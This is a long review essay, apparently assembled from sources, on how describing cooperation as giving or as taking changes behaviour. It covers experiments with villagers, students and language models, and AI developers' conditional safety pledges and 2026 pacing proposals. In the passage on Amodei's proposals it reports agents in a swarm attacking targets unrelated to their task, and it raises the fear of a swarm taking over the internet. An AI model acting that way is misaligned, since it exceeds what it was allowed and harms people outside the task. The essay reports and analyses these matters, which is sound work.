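In a threshold game, even a selfish player should contribute if the group would otherwise fall just short. *Coordinating on good and bad outcomes in threshold games* (Schuch, Nhim and Richter, 2025) studied such a game with villagers in Cambodia, most of them farmers, many of whom also fished. They played once, in groups of three. Each player received six banknotes, worth about 25 US cents apiece, and divided them between a personal envelope, whose contents they kept, and a group envelope. If the three group envelopes held at least nine notes in total, every member received a bonus of six notes. Otherwise there was no bonus, and the group lost the notes in those envelopes.

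A player who puts in g notes therefore earns 12 − g if the group succeeds and 6 − g if it fails. If each player puts in three notes, everyone ends up with nine, compared with six if nobody contributes. A player who expects her partners to put in between three and eight notes should make up the difference to nine, although at three she only breaks even. She should put in nothing if she expects fewer than three, because the group cannot reach nine, or if she expects nine or more, because it will succeed without her.

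In the positive version, participants read that they would get the bonus if the green envelopes held nine notes or more. In the negative version, they read that they would get nothing from the group fund if the white envelopes held more than nine. Everyone sorted the same notes into the same envelopes, so the versions differed in how they described the externality, not in whether participants gave or took. Before deciding, participants guessed how much their two partners would contribute, and a correct guess earned one more note.

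| Average per participant, in notes | Positive wording | Negative wording |
|---|---|---|
| Contributed | 3.41 | 2.91 |
| Expected from the two partners together | 5.44 | 6.99 |
| Partners' actual contribution, compared with the guess | 1.38 more | 1.08 less |
| Own contribution above the selfish best response to that guess | 0.63 | 1.57 |
| Participants whose group reached the threshold | 80% | 57% |

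The analysis covers 276 people, or about 46 groups per version. A rough 95% confidence interval for the gap in success runs from 4 to 41 percentage points, so its direction is much more certain than its size.

The Cambodian participants expected more of their partners under the negative wording, whereas players in Bonn expected less of one another when taking. In a linear game, optimism about others encourages people who like to match contributions to give more. Near a threshold, it can convince them that the group needs less from them. People in both versions contributed more than their own guesses called for, as if to guard against a shortfall. Under the positive wording, their partners also exceeded expectations, which left a comfortable margin. Under the negative wording, participants expected too much of their partners, so most of that margin disappeared.

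Schuch and colleagues suggest that the threat of a collective loss sounded urgent, so people assumed that others would act on it. They did not test this explanation. Expectations also cannot explain the whole gap, because among people with the same expectations, those who read the negative wording still contributed less. Practice may explain part of it. All participants had just played a linear public goods game, which Schuch and colleagues acknowledge may have made the positive version easier to follow.

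### Learning from near misses

In repeated threshold games, framing effects can emerge more slowly. Sonnemans, Schram and Offerman (1998), in *Public good provision and public bad prevention*, described the same yes-or-no choice either as providing something good or as preventing something bad. People behaved similarly in both versions for about the first five of 20 rounds, after which a difference appeared and grew. Overall, players cooperated 51.5% of the time in the provision version and 39.9% in the prevention version. The difference seems more likely to come from what people learned during play than from an immediate distaste for one description, which would have affected the first round.

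*Impulse balance and framing effects in threshold public good games* (Cartwright, Stepanova and Xue, 2018) offers a theory of this learning. After each round, a player looks back and sees what would have paid better. Suppose a group of five needs three contributors, contributing costs E, and success pays each member V. A player who did not contribute when the group was one contributor short missed a gain of V − E and feels an impulse to contribute next time. A player who contributed when the group failed, or when it would have succeeded anyway, wasted E and feels an impulse to stop.

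If each player cooperates with probability p, the chance that exactly two of the other four cooperate is P = 6p²(1 − p)². In the Give frame, behaviour settles down when

(1 − p) × P × (V − E) = λ × p × (1 − P) × E.

The left side of the equation is the average impulse to start contributing, and the right side is the average impulse to stop. The weight λ is usually below 1, so people respond more readily to impulses to do what the experimenter asks about than to impulses not to do it. The experimenter asks about contributing in the Give frame and withdrawing in the Take frame, so switching from Give to Take moves λ to the other side of the equation and lowers cooperation.

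Cartwright and colleagues tested this with 60 people in the United Kingdom and 120 in China, who played 20 rounds with a low benefit and 20 with a high one. Players read instructions either to give tokens, with a description of the good this did, or to withdraw them, with a description of the harm. The frames thus differed in the action, where the tokens started and how the externality was described. The predictions below use λ = 0.5 and E = 6.

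| Share of choices that were cooperative | Give, predicted | Give, actual | Take, predicted | Take, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High benefit (V = 31) | 72% | 73% | 55% | 62% |
| Low benefit (V = 13) | 57% | 56% | 0% | 41% |

The theory's predictions are very accurate for the Give frame but badly wrong for the Take frame with a low benefit, where it predicts that cooperation will die out, yet 41% of choices were cooperative. The gap between frames was somewhat larger with the low benefit, as predicted, but the gaps were 16 points with the low benefit and 11 with the higher one, whereas the theory had implied 57 and 17. Cartwright and colleagues concede that players may feel an extra pull towards contributing in the Give frame but no equal pull towards withdrawing in the Take frame.

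Near misses provide more direct support. When a group fell one short of the threshold, 34% of those who had not cooperated in the Give frame switched to cooperating in the next round, compared with 18% in the Take frame.

Cartwright and colleagues say other experimenters missed the effect because their players had no stable group or setting in which to learn. That may be true of the experiments they discuss, but a frame can also matter in threshold games without any learning, since the Cambodian participants played only once and had no results to learn from.

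### A prize to win or a prize to keep

In *Framing Effects in Public Goods* (2008), Iturbe-Ormaetxe, Ponti and colleagues found an effect in the opposite direction when a group needed several contributors. Their 144 students in Alicante played in groups of three that changed every round. Each student was randomly assigned a private cost of contributing, between 0 and 55 pesetas, and decided whether to contribute. Every student played two versions of the game. In one, each member won 50 pesetas if enough of them contributed. In the other, each member lost 50 pesetas from their starting money if too few contributed, and non-contributors gained the amount that contributing would have cost them. The versions thus differed in which outcomes looked like gains and which looked like losses.

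| Contributors needed | Contributed, prize to win | Contributed, prize to keep |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 36% | 28% |
| 2 of 3 | 39% | 46% |
| 3 of 3 | 31% | 58% |

The proposed explanation is prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and mind losses more than they enjoy equal gains. This example assumes that losses count double and leaves out the theory's further claim that people misjudge probabilities. In a group that needs all three members to contribute, a player whose contribution would cost c thinks both partners will contribute with probability s.

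Suppose a player weighs losses twice as heavily as gains and believes the others will contribute with probability s. With a prize of 50 pesetas to win, contributing c brings her a gain of 50 − c if the others contribute and a loss of c if they do not. She should contribute if s × (50 − c) is greater than 2 × (1 − s) × c, which means c must be below 50s ÷ (2 − s). With a prize to keep, she loses 50 with probability 1 − s if she contributes. If she does not, she loses the prize but keeps c, for a certain net loss of 50 − c. Both options now involve losses, so the double weight cancels out and she should contribute if c is below 50s. If she thinks s is one half, she will pay up to about 17 pesetas to win the prize but up to 25 to keep it.

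Expectations reinforced the difference. When the group needed everyone to contribute, 55% of guesses were that both partners would do so if the group already had the prize and had to keep it, but only 29% if they had to win it. In the 2011 journal version, the team reports that prospect theory also predicts the reversal at low thresholds. The theory predicts the direction of the differences better than the amounts contributed. In the original calibration, it predicted no contributions when three students had to cooperate to win the prize, but 31% of choices were contributions.

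The two experiments may have produced opposite results because the Alicante students had money in their accounts and could lose it, while the Cambodian participants heard about a bad outcome but never held the bonus.

Ginzburg, Guerra and Lekfuangfu (2023), in *Critical Mass in Collective Action*, instead changed both the action and where the tokens started. Among 297 students in Bangkok, some decided whether to contribute tokens to a common pool, and others whether to withdraw their contribution from it. Groups had 3, 5, 9 or 11 members and needed half or all of them to cooperate. Contributing cost 4 or 6 tokens, success paid everyone 12, and participants learned no results between rounds.

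Overall, cooperation was about 4 percentage points lower in the Take frame, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −11 to +4. The frame made a statistically significant difference in only two of the 16 combinations of group size, threshold and cost. The Take frame lowered cooperation in groups of three that needed everyone to cooperate and faced the low cost, and raised it in groups of five that needed half to cooperate and faced the high cost. Neither result deserves much weight, because about one in 16 comparisons would be significant at the 5% level by chance. Kotani, Managi and Tanaka also found no framing effect in a threshold game.

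In Bangkok, the threshold mattered far more than the frame. People were 32 percentage points more likely to cooperate when the group needed everyone than when it needed half. In groups of 3 and 5, cooperation rose enough that they succeeded more often under the harder requirement. In groups of 9 and 11 it rose less, and the higher threshold had no detectable effect on success. Requiring everyone removes the temptation to leave the work to others, but it also means any one member can make the group fail, and that risk grows with group size.

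### When some players see the others' choices first

The players in these games have had equal power. Cox, Ostrom and colleagues (2013), in *Provision versus Appropriation in Symmetric and Asymmetric Social Dilemmas*, also studied games in which some players chose after seeing what others had done. They distinguish provision games, in which selfish people pass up a chance to create a surplus, from appropriation games, in which selfish people destroy a surplus that already exists. Appropriation led to significantly less cooperation than provision when players moved one after another, but not when everyone chose at once.

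In the four-player game with a return of 0.4, suppose the first three players all leave their 20 tokens in the pool. The last player earns 32 points if she cooperates. If she can keep or take only her own 20 tokens, defecting gains her the usual 12 points. If the rules also let her take what the others left, she can take all 80 tokens, which gains her 48 points and leaves the others with nothing.

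The early players have to decide without knowing whether a later player will exploit them. If they expect her to, they should leave nothing, because she may take any token they leave. Lower cooperation under taking could therefore come from late movers who take more, from early movers who fear that they will, or from both. Both happened in the leadership experiments by Frackenpohl, Hillenbrand and Kube.

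"Revealed altruism" offers one reason why late movers might take more. They may feel less grateful to people who left a full pool alone than to people who filled an empty one.

In a follow-up played over many rounds, *Power asymmetry in repeated play of provision and appropriation games*, Cox, Sadiraj and Walker (2024) gave powerful players both kinds of advantage, privileged information and the ability to take what others had provided or had refrained from taking. They compared equal and unequal power in both provision and appropriation games with equivalent payoffs, and found that unequal power was harmful. Provision had positive externalities and appropriation had negative ones, so the externality changed together with the act and the starting place.

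### Breaking a set quota

In the experiments described so far, players could leave as much or as little as they liked, but many real arrangements set a quota. An online experiment in the winter of 2020–21 tested whether people break a quota more readily when taking than when giving. The participants were 202 Mechanical Turk workers, half in each frame, who belonged to communities of 100 sharing a joint account.

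In the Give frame, players started with 1,200 to 2,000 points, and the rule required them to keep 1,000 and give the rest. In the Take frame, they started with 0 to 800 points, and the rule allowed them to take only enough to reach 1,000. The community then divided the joint account equally among all members who had at least 1,000 points of their own. If everyone obeyed, each would finish with 1,600 points, worth $3.20. Before choosing an amount, all players had to select "I agree" beside a statement committing them to the rule, but they faced no penalty for breaking it.

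| What players did | Give frame | Take frame |
|---|---|---|
| Broke the rule to keep or take too much | 33% | 50% |
| Followed the rule to the point | 47% | 25% |
| Gave more or took less than the rule required | 21% | 26% |

More people broke their word in the Take frame (p = 0.007, one-sided test), but those who did were not significantly greedier, taking an average of 426 points too many, while rule-breakers in the Give frame held back 386. The share who followed the rule exactly fell by almost half in the Take frame. This resembles the shift towards the extremes in the Essex experiment, although the rise in excessive generosity here could easily be due to chance.

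The players with the smallest allowance in the Take frame were the most likely to exceed it. Among those who started with 800 points and were allowed to take only 200, 80% exceeded their allowance, compared with 21% of those who started with nothing and were allowed to take 1,000. Starting points made no clear difference in the Give frame.

The opportunity to cheat may explain part of this. A Give player who owed 200 points could cheat by at most 200, while a Take player with an allowance of 200 could take up to 1,200 and so cheat by up to 1,000. The two games pay the same if everyone obeys, but the rewards for cheating differ. Take players also started below the 1,000 points they needed for a share of the joint account, while Give players started above it, so the frames differed in players' need for points as well as in the act and the starting place.

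The experiment is also not a social dilemma like the four-player game, because points in the joint account did not multiply. Obedience made earnings more equal but did not make the community any richer. The experiment is therefore better evidence about whether people keep to a fair share they have agreed to than about whether they will give something up for a larger common gain.

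## Results from other countries, officials and language models

Students and online workers made most of the choices described so far. The Danish sample was broader and the Cambodian experiment recruited villagers, but these participants also decided alone and for themselves. Governments and companies decide through officials and teams, who come from many countries and increasingly ask AI systems for advice.

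### The same game in four places

Goerg and Walkowitz (2010), in *On the prevalence of framing effects across subject-pools*, ran one two-person game in Abu-Dis in the West Bank, Chengdu in China, Helsinki and Jerusalem. It is the prisoner's dilemma that they later used with Rand to study expectations, but with 10 tokens per player instead of 100. In the Give frame, a player who transfers a tokens to her partner, when the partner transfers b to her, earns

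10 − a + 2b.

In the Take frame, a player who transfers a tokens from her partner's account to her own, when the partner takes b from hers, earns

a + 2 × (10 − b).

The payoffs are the same in both frames. Each token of cooperation lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises her partner's by 2, the same ratio of cost to benefit for others as in the four-player game.

A player decides about her own tokens in the giving version and her partner's in the taking version, so the frames differ in both the act and where the tokens start. Goerg and Walkowitz describe giving as a positive externality and taking as a negative one, but the wording of the instructions hardly changes. Both versions avoid the words "give" and "take", and even in the taking version players read that the partner receives double whatever they leave.

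Participants in Abu-Dis, in the West Bank, and Chengdu cooperated substantially more in the Give frame, while those in Helsinki and Jerusalem showed no framing effect. *Presentation Effects in Cross-Cultural Experiments* (Goerg and Walkowitz, 2008) had already reported the Abu-Dis and Jerusalem results in detail. At the university in each of those two places, 20 students per frame played once, on paper, with instructions in Arabic or Hebrew.

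| Average, out of 10 tokens | Give frame | Take frame |
|---|---|---|
| West Bank: given or left to the partner | 7.10 | 2.65 |
| West Bank: expected from the partner | 6.05 | 2.75 |
| Jerusalem: given or left to the partner | 4.40 | 4.55 |
| Jerusalem: expected from the partner | 3.40 | 3.40 |

The West Bank gap of about 45 percentage points is almost three times the one Khadjavi and Lange found in Hamburg. Based on the reported standard deviations, the 95% confidence interval for the West Bank gap is about 3.0 to 5.9 tokens. In Jerusalem, the interval runs from about 2.2 tokens more cooperation in the Take frame to 1.9 more in the Give frame. That range includes an effect as large as Hamburg's, so the Jerusalem result is only weak evidence that the frame makes no difference there.

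The evidence that the effect differs between the West Bank and Jerusalem is much better. Goerg and Walkowitz tested this by comparing every Give player with every Take player, which treats the 40 people at each site as 400 observations and so overstates the certainty. But a simpler calculation from the standard deviations also finds a difference, with the effect 4.6 tokens higher in the West Bank than in Jerusalem and an interval of roughly 2.2 to 7.0.

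Comparing the two populations in only one frame would give a misleading picture of both. West Bank students look more cooperative than the other group in the Give frame (7.10 against 4.40) and less cooperative in the Take frame (2.65 against 4.55, though p = 0.076). Averaged over both frames, the two groups cooperated about equally. In the Take frame, participants in Chengdu also cooperated significantly less than those in Helsinki and Jerusalem.

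No one knows why the places differ. Goerg and Walkowitz suggest that the West Bank students may have taken more because they feared losing tokens to their partners, and that people in an ethnically divided society such as Israel may bring fixed habits to any game like this. They tested neither idea, and with only four sites, almost any trait that separates Abu-Dis and Chengdu from Helsinki and Jerusalem would fit the results. They also cite a 2001 questionnaire on a different kind of framing. American respondents said they would cut their red meat consumption by more when the text stressed the harm of not cutting it, which is the opposite direction to Andreoni's result. The wording made no difference to Australians.

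Expectations differed between the frames in the same places as behaviour did. This matters for a pledge between countries, because each side has to guess what people elsewhere will do. *On cooperation and trust in strategic games* (Walkowitz, 2010) also reports experiments on trust and reciprocity in three subject pools. Players predicted the behaviour of people from their own country well, but they were wrong about people in other countries. Those experiments didn't compare giving with taking, but they give a reason to doubt that one government can easily foresee how another will respond to the same offer.

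### Officials and teams

None of the researchers discussed so far recruited politicians, diplomats or climate negotiators to play in Give and Take frames, or had a team decide as a single player. Applying their results to officials is therefore an extrapolation.

Gallier, Kesternich and colleagues came closer to diplomacy with a public goods experiment in the United Nations Youth Associations Network, though the participants were young people rather than working negotiators. They modelled the Paris Agreement's process for countries to review their climate commitments and raise them over time. Players had unequal endowments, and the researchers varied the contributions already in place when the game began. They therefore varied the starting position, which is one part of the give-take frame, but did not compare giving with taking.

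When the Nottingham researchers excluded students who had made mistakes about payoffs, the gap in matching barely shrank. This gives little support to the idea that officials would see through a frame because they understand incentives better than students do. A team may be more likely than an individual to notice that the two descriptions are equivalent, since only one member has to point it out. But people who know the payoffs are equal can still find a rival's contribution kinder than a rival's restraint.

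Officials also answer to people outside the dilemma, such as voters. In Cubitt and colleagues' study of moral judgments, students acting as outside observers blamed a free rider more for giving nothing than for withdrawing everything. If voters judge the same way, an official who takes as much as possible from a common pool risks less criticism than one who refuses to contribute, even if the pool ends up equally empty. The frame could then matter at least as much to officials as to students. This is a conjecture, because the students judged a fictional player in a small game rather than their own government.

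### Language models that vote on survival

A language model's advice to an official may depend heavily on how the official describes the situation. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, put two versions of a life-or-death vote to 82 models from 11 families. In the version that emphasises individual survival, every living human must choose A or B. Anyone who chooses A survives, and anyone who chooses B dies if fewer than half choose B. In the version that emphasises the group, those who choose B die if more than half choose A, and everyone survives if more than half choose B.

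Each model answered each version 20 times, with no memory of its earlier answers. These are the overall results and those for some of the families:

| Family | Models | Chose B, individual emphasis | Chose B, group emphasis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 11 families | 82 | 4% | 69% |
| GPT | 18 | 9% | 71% |
| Qwen | 15 | 5% | 71% |
| Claude | 14 | 0% | 71% |
| Gemini | 4 | 0% | 38% |
| DeepSeek | 3 | 25% | 35% |
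| Mistral | 3 | 0% | 100% |

The figures count refusals and other unusable answers as not choosing B, which understates some of the shifts. Claude models chose A all 210 times they named an option in the first version, and B all 200 times they named one in the second.

The two versions have the same outcomes except in an exact tie. In the individual version, those who chose B survive a tie, while the group version doesn't define that case. The group version also omits the statement that every living human has to choose. These small differences seem unlikely to explain a shift of 65 percentage points.

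Wang and Zhang varied whether the text emphasises the individual or the group, not whether players give or take. They call option B the cooperative choice, but the vote is not a social dilemma, since everyone also survives if everyone chooses A. Choosing B helps only if some others choose it too. The results are therefore strong evidence that wording can reverse a model's answer, at least for this pair of prompts, but they provide little evidence about whether models will give something up for a common gain.

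### Defaults in an extraction game and a contribution game

The October 2026 experiment in *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings* (Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts, 2026) included taking and contributing, but in different games. Both games have four players. In the extraction game, each player takes between 0 and 30 tokens from a shared resource, and each token is worth less as the group takes more. Selfish players would take about 18 each in equilibrium, while the group does best if each takes about 11.5. In the contribution game, each player contributes between 0 and 30 tokens, and the group needs a total of 60. If it falls short, the players lose what they contributed.

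The researchers tested four GPT-5 models (5.1, 5.4, 5.4 mini and 5.4 nano), Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5 9B. Each model made a single decision with no feedback, first without any suggestion and then with a number already filled in. The researchers read off the probability that the model assigned to each possible answer, so they did not need to repeat each trial many times. They measured the default's pull as the increase in the probability of the pre-filled number. If a model chooses 18 with a probability of 20% without a suggestion and 90% when 18 is already filled in, the pull is 70 percentage points.

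Four sentences introduced the default, and these are the average pulls in percentage points:

| What the model read about the number | Extraction game | Contribution game |
|---|---|---|
| It is pre-selected, and you can change it | 53 | 41 |
| It has been pre-filled, and you may keep it or choose another | 70 | 43 |
| It is shown by default, and you can select whatever you prefer | 42 | 15 |
| The system suggests it, and you should choose your preferred number | 70 | 32 |

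The payoffs stay constant within each column, so comparing the sentences is a fair test of wording. Comparing the columns doesn't test giving against taking, because the two games differ in the act, in the shape of the payoffs and in whether the text emphasises a gain or a possible loss. Montero-Porras and colleagues say that none of these alone can account for the difference between the columns.

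The averages also hide large differences between models. With the first sentence, GPT-5.4 followed defaults in the extraction game (an average pull of 63 points) but hardly at all in the contribution game (4 points). Llama 3.3 followed them more in the contribution game (96 points) than in the extraction game (35 points). A small change of wording could matter just as much. When 18 was filled in for extraction, Llama chose it with a probability of 99% after the first sentence and 0% after the third. The third sentence weakened both cooperative and harmful defaults, so using it to guard against harmful ones would also weaken cooperative ones.

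The team tested only seven models whose probabilities are available and could not include Claude or Gemini, so the sample is not representative. Still, when someone asks a model to review a draft quota, the number in the draft may influence the answer.

Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, found more stability. They had language models play a public goods game, a common-pool game and a game in which the group faces a collective risk. A statistical description of each model's priorities and decision habits, fitted to its choices in one game, helped predict its choices in the others. Its answers to standard preference questions outside the games did not predict them consistently. A model may well have steady leanings and still be easy to sway with a suggested number. The games also have different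 payoffs, so the results cannot isolate the effect of the frame.

### Models that only give, and models that prefer not to act

Many experiments with language models use only one frame. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025), for example, used prompts about how many points the model would "give" to a partner. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also used only contributions. Seven copies of a model each received 20 tokens in each of 15 rounds, and could join a group whose members could fine or reward one another. Four ordinary models contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens on average. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, contributed between 5.4 and 12.6. These models are all old now, and their contributions to an empty pool do not measure how much they would have taken from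 a full one.

Comparing such results with those from extraction games does not solve the problem, because the payoffs usually change too. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) covers 38 games, including public goods games with returns of 0.8 and 0.5 and a harvest game in which everyone gets nothing if the total harvest exceeds 70. A model that contributes generously in the public goods games and takes heavily in the harvest game may simply be responding to different incentives.

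The language of the prompt can also affect cooperation. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), models played ten rounds of a public goods game in English or Vietnamese. Cooperation started at roughly 40–60%, but often fell faster and further in Vietnamese. Language is a frame only in the broad sense, but the result suggests that two governments could put the same dilemma to the same model in different languages and get different advice.

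A moral benchmark tests something closer to the difference between giving and not taking. Cooperating means acting in the Give frame and refraining from action in the Take frame, so a general preference for inaction would affect the two frames differently. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, tested eight models for such a preference with 218 pairs of moral dilemmas. In one pair, a friend can put down a badly injured deer. In one version, the model decides whether to have the friend do it. In the other, the friend is about to do it and the model decides whether to intervene. A model that answers "no" both times leaves the deer alive in the first version and lets it be killed in the second, so it seems to favour inaction for its own sake.

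The share of pairs with two "no" answers ranged from 6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55% for Gemma 3 12B. Larger models gave two "no" answers less often than smaller ones in the same family. In Llama 3.1, the share fell from 49% with 8 billion parameters to 11% with 70 billion. The benchmark exaggerates how common the bias is, because Lee and colleagues kept only dilemmas that divided a panel of AI personas representing five schools of moral philosophy. The average share was about 30% on those dilemmas and 17% on a random sample from the full set.

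A model with this bias would tend to contribute too little when giving and withdraw too little when taking, so it would look more cooperative in the Take frame, whereas people match others less in that frame. This is only a prediction, because the dilemmas involved no payoffs and no other players to match. Having a language model fill in the Nottingham tables could test it directly, since they cover both frames with equal payoffs.

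## How AI companies and governments word their pledges of restraint

AI developers write their own pledges, whereas players in laboratory experiments received instructions written by researchers. Developers therefore choose the starting point, the act that counts as restraint, and whether to describe benefits or harms. A real pledge also has to specify which of the other parties' actions count and how anyone finds out about them, both of which experimenters decided for their players.

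The most detailed pledges are in the developers' safety frameworks, where each company describes the dangerous capabilities it tests for and the safeguards it will apply.

### Anthropic's switch to conditional promises

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its first framework in September 2023, with a promise that did not depend on anyone else. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

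Anthropic dropped the commitment in February 2026. Semafor reported that one executive explained the decision by saying unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The replacement has been revised several times, and version 3.4, in force since July, was still current when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December.

Anthropic blames a collective action problem in the new version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). It argues that if one developer paused while others continued with weak safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research, and the world could end up less safe. It adds that this has not happened yet.

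In the linear game, a lone cooperator loses money but still raises the group's total, whereas on Anthropic's account a lone cooperator may lower it. If so, even someone who would cooperate alone in the laboratory has a reason to wait for the others. Anthropic may be right, but the argument is also convenient, because any developer that thinks it is more careful than its rivals can use it.

Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to alone. An appendix links the two with promises that depend on competitors:

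| What Anthropic has good evidence of | What it promises |
|---|---|
| It has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and no competitor soon will | Make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as needed while it keeps a significant lead |
| Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong argument of that kind | Match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay as needed until it does |
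| One competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

A model counts as "highly capable" only if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because of automated research. In Anthropic's example, more computing power and better algorithms together amount to a ninefold scale-up in a baseline year, so doubled progress would mean a scale-up of about 81-fold in a year.

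None of the three promises requires a delay in a close race where most rivals are careful and one is not. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases but does not promise to. The Nottingham students responded to the average of what the other three left, whereas Anthropic's second promise depends on its least careful rival. If each of three rivals independently had an 80% chance of meeting the standard, there would be only a 51% chance that all three met it.

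Uncertainty also makes a delay less likely, because Anthropic has to hold back only if it has "clear" or "strong" evidence about its competitors, and it concedes that it will often lack that information.

Outsiders can follow Anthropic's conduct through risk reports, which it promises every three to six months. An external reviewer must see a nearly complete version if the report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits important information. If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by pointing to the risks that rivals already pose, it must explain how it compares with them. These measures give Anthropic very little of the information about rivals that its promises depend on.

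### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI starts from the opposite position. When it revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported that the provision about rivals drew criticism. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

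Anthropic promises to do more if all its relevant rivals behave well, while OpenAI reserves the right to do less if one behaves badly. A single careless company can therefore prevent Anthropic's extra delay from starting, or allow OpenAI to reduce safeguards that would otherwise stay in place. OpenAI's trigger is also easier to observe than Anthropic's, because a release is public and the strength of a rival's safety argument is a matter of judgement.

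The check on overall risk may protect less than it seems to. The exception opens when a rival releases a dangerous system, and a second such system probably adds less to the total risk, which makes the check easier to pass. The clause also concerns safeguards rather than capability, so OpenAI could keep every safeguard and still build the most capable model it can.

In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind wrote more vaguely that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones. A rival would have trouble knowing how to meet this condition.

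### What the heads of the laboratories have offered

Within nine hours on Saturday 12 September 2026, the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace of development, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the fullest proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that developers must slow how fast they improve their models, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet. He stressed that "pacing" did not mean halting.

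Amodei sorted his proposals into steps by how much cooperation they need. Anthropic committed, without waiting for anyone else, to give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. The second step, which includes limits on the rate of progress, requires companies in democratic countries to coordinate, and the third requires coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic therefore offered transparency unconditionally and left most of the slowing to joint action. Amodei argues that joint action would give developers time for safety work without losing their commercial advantage or America's lead.

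ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the unconditional step a "great idea" and said his company would do the same. This is encouraging, but a developer gives up much less capability by letting evaluators in than it would by slowing down.

Amodei thought the most feasible agreement with China would be a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. He thought it would be harder to agree on testing models before release, and harder still to agree on a speed limit for AI that improves itself. He argued that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would sacrifice little strategic advantage, and compared the limit to Cold War treaties that capped missiles but left each side its deterrent.

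By the end of November, Amodei (2026) was more specific. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and asked for legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves without people. A law would change the problem for American companies, since each could count on some enforcement against the others, but it would not by itself restrain companies elsewhere.

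OpenAI's leaders also made offers. Sina's *OpenAI首席科学家预警* (2026) reports that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wanted frontier developers to set joint thresholds for research, tied to progress in understanding and monitoring their models. Landymore's *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026) reports that on 30 November Altman called for limits on how far superintelligence can exceed people. The limits could rise as safety measures and human abilities improved. Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) describes this as an agreement between laboratories, with safeguards required before each step up. Like Amodei, Altman insists that pacing does not mean stopping (see also Kanchwala, *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*).

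These offers to slow down together lack numbers, so a rival who wanted to accept would not know how much to slow down or how much smarter than people its AI could be. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* reports that Altman presented employees with three proposals that the industry had discussed, and predicts that getting all the developers to agree will be hard. Some detail may come soon, since EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic is preparing a policy framework on the speed of development.

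### Governments, a draft treaty and calls for a halt

On the same day as Altman's statement, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*, the Prime Minister's Office (2026) said Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

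Burnham talks about preserving something that people already have, but the listed measures are mostly things for countries and companies to provide, and none of them caps capability. The outline also doesn't cover what happens if a country breaks the agreement. According to *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026), Burnham wants international principles before a dedicated British AI bill, so Britain is making some of its own legislation wait for other countries.

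The American government has preferred voluntary self-regulation. In September 2026 President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The companies can meet these terms without slowing down. ABC News reports that Trump had pushed back against a slowdown and that the White House did not want to lose its edge over China.

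In his second essay, Amodei welcomes the White House's steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline would help each side learn about the other's accidents but would not limit either side's models. In its July 2025 Global AI Governance Action Plan, China calls for international cooperation on safety but does not propose a mutual cap on training.

Proposals for an actual cap come from outside governments. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, drafted *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, under which a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ computing operations. This cap is far below what developers already use, since a common estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, is about 20 times as high.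 Scher and colleagues assume that the parties do not trust one another, so members would track AI chips and verify their use.

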